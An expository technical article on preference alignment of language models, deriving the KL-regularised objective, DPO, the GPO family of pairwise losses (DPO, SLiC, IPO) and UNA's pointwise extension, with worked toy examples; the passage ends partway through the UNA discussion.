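# Combining offline reward signals in one objective for aligning language models

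## Training a language model on recorded preferences

Preference alignment is the stage of a language model's training in which developers use judgements of responses, from people or from programs, to change how the model answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and generates a response by drawing one token after another. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, fits those probabilities to trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the internet. A model that has only been pretrained continues documents rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a purely pretrained model, gives the right name and then continues with text about an executive order, an internet gambling law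 and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names George W. Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

Lambert divides this further training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses and teaches it the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning uses judgements about which responses are better, and it mostly changes style, with a smaller gain in capability. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies to tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning acts on whole responses and also uses bad ones, so it lowers the probability of some responses as well as raising that of others.

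The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$. It defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually as it was after supervised fine-tuning.

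### What the records contain

The most common record is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that a labeller preferred, and a response $y_l$ that the labeller liked less. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so any method that learns from their choices has to treat a single recorded preference as noisy.

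Other records are pointwise, meaning that each one judges a single response. The same contractors rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked yes-or-no boxes for faults such as made-up facts or violent content (OpenAI used these for evaluation, not for training). A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in a chat product also produces pointwise labels. Scores can also come from software. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) uses two such sources together. One is a reward model, a separate network trained to predict human preferences, which returns a real number. The other is a mathematics checker, which compares the final answer with a known one and returns 1 or 0. Here, an explicit reward is any score from outside the policy, whether assigned by a person, a rule or a model.

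Scores are easy to convert into pairs. For open-ended prompts, Lanchantin and colleagues paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. For mathematics, they paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one, and skipped prompts whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. A pair records which response scored higher but not by how much, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same record as scores of 0.51 and 0.49.

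### The objective and its solution

Suppose for now that a reward $r(x,y)$ is available for every response. Most preference methods start from the same goal, which is to earn high reward without moving far from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

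Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts and $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so its scores become unreliable when the policy's responses are very different from that data. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

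This objective has an exact solution, and almost everything later in the subject leans on it. Take one prompt and write the objective as a single sum:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] \;=\; -\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

The denominator on the right looks like a probability distribution over responses, except that its values need not sum to one. Dividing by their sum repairs that. The sum is the partition function, and the repaired distribution is $\pi^*$:

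$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ back in turns the objective for this prompt into

$$\beta\log Z(x)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward. A large $\beta$ keeps $\pi^*$ close to the reference, while a small $\beta$ concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses. Any response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under $\pi^*$, whatever its reward.

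For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, with reference probability 0.5 each and rewards 1 and 0, and let $\beta=1$. Then $Z=0.5e+0.5\approx1.859$ and $\log Z\approx0.62$. The optimal policy gives $y_1$ a probability of $0.5e/1.859\approx0.731$ and $y_2$ the remaining 0.269. Its expected reward is 0.731 and its KL penalty is 0.111, so the objective is 0.62, which matches $\log Z$ as the formula predicts. The reference policy scores 0.5. Always answering $y_1$ gives a reward of 1 but a penalty of $\log 2\approx0.693$, for a total of 0.307. With $\beta=10$, the optimal probability of $y_1$ is only 0.525.

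Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real responses, because it is a sum over every possible response. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the vocabulary of Llama 3 as 128,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{510}$ different responses of 100 tokens. The formula for $\pi^*$ therefore describes the target but gives no direct way to build it.

### From rewards to choices

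Pairs contain choices, so a model of choice has to link them to rewards. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Zeng and colleagues derive it from the idea of random utility: a labeller perceives each response's reward plus some random noise and picks whichever total is larger. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the probability that the labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

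$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Labellers choose either response with probability 0.5 when the rewards are equal, and choose the higher-reward response with probability 0.731 when the gap is 1. This is a separate quantity from the probability that the optimal policy produces that response. The two matched in the toy case only because the reference probabilities were equal and $\beta$ was 1. If the reference probability of $y_1$ were 0.1, labellers would still choose it 73% of the time, but the optimal policy would produce it 23% of the time.

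The model makes two assumptions that people do not always meet. The first is that preferences do not form systematic cycles, in which labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The second is that all labellers judge by one shared reward, with some noise. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that both assumptions fail in practice, and that the types of labeller who produced the data cannot be identified from pairwise comparisons alone.

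Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Adding any amount $f(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt $x$ therefore changes neither the choice probabilities nor $\pi^*$. In $\pi^*$, the extra factor $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$, so it cancels. Preference data cannot determine the zero point of the reward, but the best policy does not depend on it.

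### Direct preference optimisation

The older way to use pairs is to fit a reward model first and then train the policy against it. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model, and their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), became the usual starting point for training on recorded pairs. The trick is to read the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

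$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Every reward function thus corresponds to the policy that is optimal for it, up to a constant for each prompt. Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula for a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$. Both answer the same prompt, so both carry the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it:

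$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The sum over $10^{510}$ responses has gone. What remains needs four probabilities, and the two models can compute each of them in one pass over the text. The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and chooses $\theta$ to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. The quantity to minimise is the negative log-likelihood:

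$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The term $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely than under the reference and negative for those made less likely. In the toy case, the optimal policy has implicit rewards of $\log(0.731/0.5)\approx0.38$ and $\log(0.269/0.5)\approx-0.62$. Each is lower than the true reward, 1 or 0, by $\log Z\approx0.62$, so the gap between them is still exactly 1.

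For each pair, a gradient step on the loss raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, with a weight proportional to $\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the sigmoid is 0.5. It falls to 0.05 for a pair that the policy orders correctly by a margin of 3 and rises to 0.95 for a pair that it orders wrongly by the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naïve version without this weighting could cause the model's text to degenerate.

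DPO recovers $\pi^*$ if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, there are enough of them, and the policy is flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$. If labellers in the toy case choose $y_1$ in 73.1% of comparisons, the loss is lowest at an implicit-reward gap of 1, which puts the policy's probabilities at 0.731 and 0.269. If the records contain only one comparison, which $y_1$ won, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and this is one source of over-fitting.

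### The online pipeline

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model $r_\phi$ to the pairs by minimising $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$. It then runs a loop in which the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy before it generates the next batch. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the loop. The prompts in the loop had no human labels, because the reward model supplied the scores. RLHF is called "online" because the policy generates new responses during training, but the human judgements behind the reward model may be as old as those in any DPO dataset.

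During training, the score of each response includes the penalty and is given by $R(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, changes the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to $R$. This gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. If all the scores are positive, for example, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, including the poor ones. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the policy's average score on that prompt, so that only responses that score better than expected gain probability. The difference between the score and the baseline is called the advantage. The three algorithms in common use differ mainly in how they compute the baseline.

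Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the value model or critic, to predict the reward still to come at each token. It also limits the size of each policy update by clipping the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the response was generated. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. PPO uses a lot of memory because it keeps the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model loaded together.

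REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) drops the value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the average score of the others as the baseline for each one. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that PPO's safeguards suit networks that start from random parameters, while a fine-tuned language model starts with most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. In its experiments with Llama and Pythia models, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and switching it off did no noticeable harm.

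Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also samples a group of responses for each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean score, usually divides by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's clipping. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used it for its V3 model, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that GRPO doesn't need a critic, a network typically as large as the policy. If one of four responses is correct and the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO gives the correct response an advantage of 1 and each of the others $-0.33$, while GRPO with the division gives 1.73 and $-0.58$. When all four scores are equal, both methods give every response an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from those scores.

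### Offline, semi-online and online training

The loss can be chosen separately from the data. DPO needs preference pairs, which can come from an existing dataset or from responses that the policy has just generated and a reward model has ranked. Lanchantin and colleagues describe these options with one parameter, $s$, the number of training steps between updates of the generating model to the current policy's parameters. In online training, $s=1$, so every batch comes from the latest policy. Semi-online training updates the generator only every 5, 10 or 100 steps in their experiments, which makes it easier to generate responses in parallel. In offline training, $s=\infty$, and all responses are collected before the first update. The staleness of a response is how far the policy has moved since the response was generated.

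The terms "off-policy" and "on-policy" are sometimes confused with "offline" and "online". Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call learning on-policy when the current policy wrote the responses and off-policy when they came from any other source. Offline data written by a person or a different model are therefore off-policy from the first update. Data written by the starting model become off-policy as soon as training changes that model.

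### Two difficulties with records

A developer who wants to train on everything in the log finds that each kind of record came with its own loss. Pairs are used with DPO and its relatives, and good-or-bad labels with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a loss modelled on a psychological theory of gains and losses. For answers that a program has checked, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that imitates the correct responses and gives the incorrect ones no weight. Numerical scores were usually used with online algorithms. These losses are hard to merge because the partition function cancels when two responses are compared but remains when there is only one. Suppose a record for the toy prompt gives $y_1$ a reward of 1. Training the implicit reward to equal 1 would be a mistake, because $\log Z$ is 0.62 and the correct value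 is therefore 0.38. A developer who doesn't know $\log Z$ can't make this correction.

The other difficulty is that a fixed dataset stays the same as the policy changes. For each recorded pair, the DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the probabilities it gives the two responses. Suppose the toy prompt has a third possible response, which is very unlikely under the reference and which no labeller saw. A policy with probabilities of 0.073 and 0.027 on the recorded pair has the same DPO loss as one with 0.731 and 0.269, although it now produces the third response nine times in ten. An online run would sample that response almost at once and score it with the reward model, whereas an offline run would continue to train on only the two recorded responses.

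## Losses for preference pairs and what they share

DPO is one of many losses for preference pairs, and some of its best-known competitors differ from it in only one place. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, brought DPO and two of these competitors, SLiC and IPO, under one formula. All three start from the margin, which is the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and the dispreferred response:

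$$z=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)=\beta\rho_\theta,\qquad \rho_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The margin starts at zero and becomes positive once the policy favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ more than the reference did. Generalised preference optimisation (GPO) averages a function $f$ of the margin over the recorded pairs:

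$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mu}\big[f(\beta\rho_\theta)\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that the recorded responses came from. Choosing $f$ chooses the method.

### Three functions of one margin

The candidates for $f$ come from binary classification. A reward model that predicts which of two responses a labeller preferred is a classifier, and the difference between its two rewards is the prediction. The number of mistakes a classifier makes has no useful gradient because it is flat almost everywhere, so statisticians use convex functions that fall as a wrong prediction improves. Tang and colleagues replaced the reward difference in these functions with the policy's margin, the same substitution that produces DPO. The table gives each loss at three margins, with its slope in brackets.

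| Method | $f(z)$ | $z=-1$ | $z=0$ | $z=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic loss) | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | 1.31 (−0.73) | 0.69 (−0.50) | 0.05 (−0.05) |
| SLiC (hinge loss) | $\max(0,1-z)$ | 2 (−1) | 1 (−1) | 0 (0) |
| IPO (squared loss) | $(z-1)^2$ | 4 (−4) | 1 (−2) | 4 (+4) |

A negative slope means that a gradient step widens the margin. All three losses widen it when training starts and when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. At a margin of 3, DPO still widens the margin weakly, and its slope never reaches zero, however large the margin. SLiC stops widening the margin once it reaches 1. IPO narrows a margin of 3 back towards 1, and penalises it as much as a margin of −1.

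The table's version of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) differs slightly from the original. According to *AMaPO* (2025), the original hinge loss compared the policy's own probabilities for the two responses, with no reference policy, and added a supervised term that raises the probability of $y_w$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes the division by reference probabilities to a later refinement. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives the gradients of the original loss and shows that once a pair reaches its margin, the gradient on $y_l$ vanishes, but the supervised term keeps raising the probability of $y_w$. The GPO version has no supervised term, so pairs that reach the margin contribute no gradient and training concentrates on those that still fall short.

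IPO, identity preference optimisation, has a derivation of its own. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, designed it to stop DPO from over-fitting. They replaced the Bradley-Terry reward with something simpler, the probability $p(y\succ\mu)$ that a labeller prefers $y$ to a response drawn from $\mu$, and kept a KL penalty of strength $\tau$. Under the best policy, the log-ratio gap between two responses is then $\big(p(y_w\succ\mu)-p(y_l\succ\mu)\big)/\tau$. A dataset does not contain these probabilities, only single choices, but each choice can serve twice: once in the recorded order with a target of $1/\tau$, and once in reverse with a target of 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives, up to a constant, one squared error around the halfway point:

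$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(\rho_\theta-\tfrac1\tau\big)^2+\rho_\theta^2\Big]=\big(\rho_\theta-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2+\text{constant}$$

Setting $\beta=2\tau$ and rescaling turns this into $(z-1)^2$.

### The same labels, different rewards

Tang and colleagues prove, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, that the equivalence behind DPO holds across the GPO family. A policy that minimises the GPO loss is the optimal KL-penalised policy for whichever reward function minimises the same $f$ on reward differences. The result is weaker than it may sound, though, because a different $f$ fits a different reward to the same labels.

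Suppose labellers choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ in 90% of comparisons. The margin that minimises the DPO loss is the log-odds, $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx2.20$. For IPO it is $2\times0.9-1=0.8$, and for SLiC it is 1. With $\beta=1$ and equal reference probabilities, the three policies give $y_1$ with probabilities of 0.90, 0.69 and 0.73. If only 60% of labellers choose $y_1$, the margin falls to 0.41 for DPO and 0.2 for IPO, but stays at 1 for SLiC, because the margin that minimises its hinge loss depends only on which response the majority preferred, not on the size of the majority.

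With more than two responses, it also matters which ones the labellers compared. IPO's target is a win rate against $\mu$, so a response gains reward if the dataset pairs it with weaker responses, even if the labellers' preferences stay the same. DPO avoids this when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the policy can represent the solution. Otherwise DPO's optimum also depends on $\mu$, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that it generally has no closed form, whereas IPO's does.

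### The squared penalty and the data behind it

The GPO loss has no explicit KL term, so something else must hold the policy near the reference. Tang and colleagues look for it by expanding the loss around a margin of zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[f(\beta\rho_\theta)\big]\approx f(0)+\underbrace{f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho_\theta]}_{\text{preference}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho_\theta^2]}_{\text{penalty}}$$

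The condition $f'(0)<0$ ensures that minimising the preference term raises the probability of preferred responses relative to dispreferred ones. The penalty term is smallest when $\rho_\theta=0$ on every recorded pair, that is, when the policy gives the two responses the same probability ratio as the reference does. The penalty's strength relative to the preference term depends on $\beta$ and $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$. This ratio is 1 for IPO and 0.5 for DPO, so near the start of training DPO behaves like IPO with half the $\beta$.

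The approximation is accurate only for small margins. For DPO it gives $0.69-z/2+z^2/8$, which has its minimum at a margin of 2, where the true DPO loss still has a slope of −0.12 and keeps falling. The SLiC loss is a straight line around zero and has no squared term, so only the kink at a margin of 1 limits how far training pushes the margin.

The penalty also differs from a KL divergence, because $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ averages over responses in the dataset, while the KL divergence averages over responses that the policy produces. Tang and colleagues show that if the pairs were sampled from the current policy, the gradient of the squared penalty, with the samples held fixed, would point in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence. The penalty is therefore a good substitute for the KL divergence while the policy still resembles the source of the data, but a poor one after the policy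 has moved to responses that the data lack.

The squared penalty can be a poor proxy for KL divergence, as the toy prompt with a third, unseen response shows. Let the reference give $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.4995 each and $y_3$ a probability of 0.001. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.730, 0.269 and 0.001 has a KL divergence of 0.11 from the reference. One that gives them 0.073, 0.027 and 0.9 has a KL divergence of 5.9. Both policies have $\rho_\theta=1$ on the recorded pair, so their squared penalty is the same. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make the same point about IPO in an appendix, where they show that infinitely many policies minimise the loss when $\mu$ never produces one of three responses. Their proof that IPO has a unique solution assumes that the data and the reference cover the same set of responses.

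Good coverage does not remove the problem entirely. In a one-dimensional example, Tang and colleagues built the reference from three bell curves and made the policy the same distribution shifted by an adjustable amount. Both penalties were zero with no shift, but the squared penalty also had local minima at other shifts, where gradient descent could stop while the KL divergence was still high.

They then tracked the squared penalty and the KL divergence while using the squared loss to train language models to summarise text. With a large $\beta$, the two rose and fell together. With a small $\beta$, the squared penalty grew quickly and was a poor guide to the KL divergence. Even where the two moved together, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32 while the squared penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3, so a small error in controlling the penalty could mean an error ten times larger in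 the KL divergence, which is what the developer cares about.

### Experiments on the choice of function

Any suitable classification loss gives a preference loss, and Tang and colleagues tried three that nobody had used for this purpose: the exponential loss $e^{-z}$, the truncated quadratic $\max(0,1-z)^2$ and the Savage loss $1/(1+e^z)^2$. The Savage loss is not convex, because it levels off at 1 for badly misordered pairs. They compared all six functions on a summarisation dataset. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled the data and then served as the judge, so the experiment had a known ground truth. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 2,000, and the team repeated it over a wide range of $\beta$.

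The six functions gave nearly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, with the win rate rising to a peak and then falling as the divergence grew. The peak came at a $\beta$ of about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and mostly about 10 for the others. At a given large $\beta$, the policy stayed closest to the reference with the squared and truncated quadratic losses, moved further away with the hinge loss, and moved furthest with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses.

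The expansion around zero explains only part of this. The exponential loss has the same ratio $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$ as the squared loss, so the two should need the same $\beta$, yet the exponential loss behaved like the logistic one. The exponential and logistic losses both have a negative slope at every margin. The behaviour of $f$ on pairs that the policy already orders correctly seems to indicate how strongly the loss regularises better than the expansion does.

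In a second experiment, the team trained on the original human labels and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, judge 2,000 summaries. The choice of $\beta$ affected the results more than the choice of $f$. All six functions did best with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1, and their best results were similar.

A later experiment makes the choice of $f$ look more important. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) trained a 770-million-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts with the logistic loss (DPO) and the squared loss (IPO). Both improved at a similar rate at first, but the logistic runs peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared-loss runs stayed level. By the end of training, the average log-ratio gap was about 73 under DPO and under 5 under IPO. This fits their theory, in which the bound on the policy's error grows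 as the curvature of the loss shrinks. The logistic loss becomes almost flat at large margins, while the squared loss has the same curvature everywhere.

The two sets of results are compatible because Tang and colleagues compared the best result each loss function reached across many values of $\beta$ and many checkpoints, while Agarwal and colleagues tracked runs that continued past their peak. A developer who can measure true quality and stop training in time loses little by using DPO, but one who has to fix the number of steps in advance has a reason to prefer the squared loss. Both studies used small models on summarisation, however, so neither shows which loss is better for large chat models.

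### When two objectives are the same

GPO groups losses that look alike on the page. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, asks whether methods with unrelated derivations are the same objective in disguise, and offers a procedure called Opal to decide. Opal writes each method as a margin between two responses and checks three conditions:

- **Transitivity.** The margin must be a difference between two scores, one for each response. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 3, then A must beat C by 5.
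- **Pair-independence.** The weight on a pair may depend on the prompt but not on which two responses are in the pair.
- **Monotonicity.** The function applied to the margin must preserve order, so that a larger margin always means a stronger preference.

A method that passes has a standard form, made up of its scores (shifted to sum to zero), its weight and its function. Two methods are equivalent if their standard forms match. For a method that fails, Opal returns a counterexample that anyone can check by hand. Of 33 methods, 25 passed, and they had 14 distinct standard forms. Ten of the 25, including DPO, had the same form.

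One of the ten, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), is derived from game theory. It treats alignment as a two-player game and looks for a policy that no rival policy can beat on average. Gaikwad rearranges the terms of SPPO's margin and arrives at DPO's margin.

GRPO differs from DPO because it divides each response's advantage by the spread of scores in its group. Gaikwad's counterexample has four responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only the first two, their advantages are 1 and −1, a gap of 2. If it contains all four, the gap between the first two shrinks to about 0.9. In DPO, other responses to the prompt cannot change a pair's margin in this way.

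Arithmetic firmly supports separating GRPO, but the merger deserves more caution. Gaikwad defines equivalence as producing the same ordering of responses, which depends only on the scores. By that standard IPO should join DPO, since both use the same scores. Opal puts IPO in a separate class because its standard form also includes the function. But if the function counts, SPPO should not match DPO either, because SPPO's original loss is a squared error rather than a logistic one. The analysis also marks IPO as monotone, although $(z-1)^2$ falls and then rises. The safest reading of a match is that the two methods compare the same quantity. Gaikwad accepts that equivalent methods can have different gradients and end training with different parameters, and DPO's collapse while IPO remained stable shows how much that can matter.

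### What a common form buys

By 2026 the GPO formula had become a standard way to present the field. Raheja and Pochhi use it in their survey under the name ΨPO, which they take from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. In the original paper, Ψ transforms the probability that a labeller prefers one response, not the policy's margin. Raheja and Pochhi add the idea that the loss is one of three separate choices: the model of how people choose, the mechanism that keeps the policy near the reference, and the source of the data. Separating these choices helps diagnose problems. For example, changing $f$ cannot make up for responses that are missing from the data, because coverage depends on the data source.

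The survey also presents KTO and GRPO as special cases of the formula, but its theorem derives only DPO, IPO and SLiC. KTO does not fit because it sums over single responses and so has no pair from which to form a margin, and GRPO fails Gaikwad's test. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) extends the formula more modestly. It transforms the preferred and dispreferred responses separately and allows an extra term for the preferred response alone. The extended formula covers the original SLiC, with its supervised term, and SimPO, which drops the reference policy and divides each log-probability by the response's length.

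For a developer who has only preference pairs, trying another $f$ is unlikely to raise the best achievable quality by much, so the effort is better spent on tuning $\beta$ and deciding when to stop training. A value of $\beta$ tuned for one loss does not carry over to another.

No choice of $f$ accounts for how much better the preferred response was. Because $f$ depends only on the policy's margin, every pair starts with the same DPO slope and has the same IPO target, however far apart the two responses' scores were. This loses no information when the labels are bare human choices, since the true reward difference is generally unknown, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out. When a reward model or a rating scale has already scored both responses, the loss discards the score difference. Some pairwise losses do use it, such as ODPO, which requires a wider margin for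 pairs with a larger score gap.

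## Scores and thumbs-up labels in the same objective

An objective that accepts scores and thumbs-up labels as well as pairs has to work on one response at a time. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy suggests how to build one:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The right-hand side is the implicit reward of the optimal policy. A developer who knew the left-hand side could therefore train the policy by ordinary regression, adjusting it until its implicit reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for each recorded response matched the left-hand side. The responses could come from any source, and training would require no sampling.

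The obstacle is $Z(x)$, because it can make the same score correspond to a large update on one prompt and almost none on another. Suppose a checker gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, and let $\beta=0.1$. On a hard problem that the reference policy solves 1% of the time, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.54. A correct answer then has a target of 0.46, which multiplies its probability by about 100. On an easy problem that the reference solves 99% of the time, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.999, so the target is 0.001 and the probability should hardly change.

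### UNA: taking Z(x) as 1

The simplest response is to leave the constant out. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *UNA*, match the implicit reward directly to the explicit one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UNA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[g\big(r(x,y),\,\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ contains the recorded responses as well as the prompts, and $g$ is any measure of difference. For numerical scores, $g$ is the squared error. For thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, the rewards are 1 and 0, and a normalising function such as $\sigma$ first maps the implicit reward to between 0 and 1. The loss can then be the squared error or binary cross-entropy, which is minus the log of the probability given to the label that the user chose. For pairs, UNA applies $-\log\sigma$ to the difference between the two implicit rewards, which is the DPO loss. The two methods have identical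 rows in the paper's results.

The earlier two-response prompt, with reference probabilities of 0.5, rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta=1$, shows what leaving out $Z$ costs. With one record of each response, equally weighted, squared-error matching minimises

$$\Big(1-\log\frac{p}{0.5}\Big)^2+\Big(0-\log\frac{1-p}{0.5}\Big)^2$$

where $p$ is the policy's probability of $y_1$. A perfect match would need probabilities of 1.359 and 0.5, which add up to 1.859, the value of $Z$. Since probabilities must add up to 1, the loss settles for a compromise at $p\approx0.66$, short of the optimal 0.731. The optimal policy has a loss of 0.77 and the compromise has 0.67, so more training or more copies of the same data would not help.

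At $p=0.731$, both implicit rewards fall short of their targets by 0.62. Because $y_2$ is the rarer response, moving a little probability to it from $y_1$ raises the log-probability of $y_2$ by 2.7 times as much as it lowers that of $y_1$. This reduces the total squared error, so minimising the error shifts probability towards the worse response. Subtracting 0.62 from both targets changes them to 0.38 and −0.62, which the optimal policy meets exactly. Matching only the difference between the rewards, which is 1, also restores $p=0.731$.

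The errors are larger when the log contains only one of the two responses. If it contains only $y_1$ with a reward of 1, the loss is lowest at $p=1$. Plain squared-error matching trains the policy to keep a response with a score of zero at its starting probability. If the log contains only $y_2$ with a reward of 0, the policy therefore stays at 0.5, although the optimal probability of $y_2$ is 0.269.

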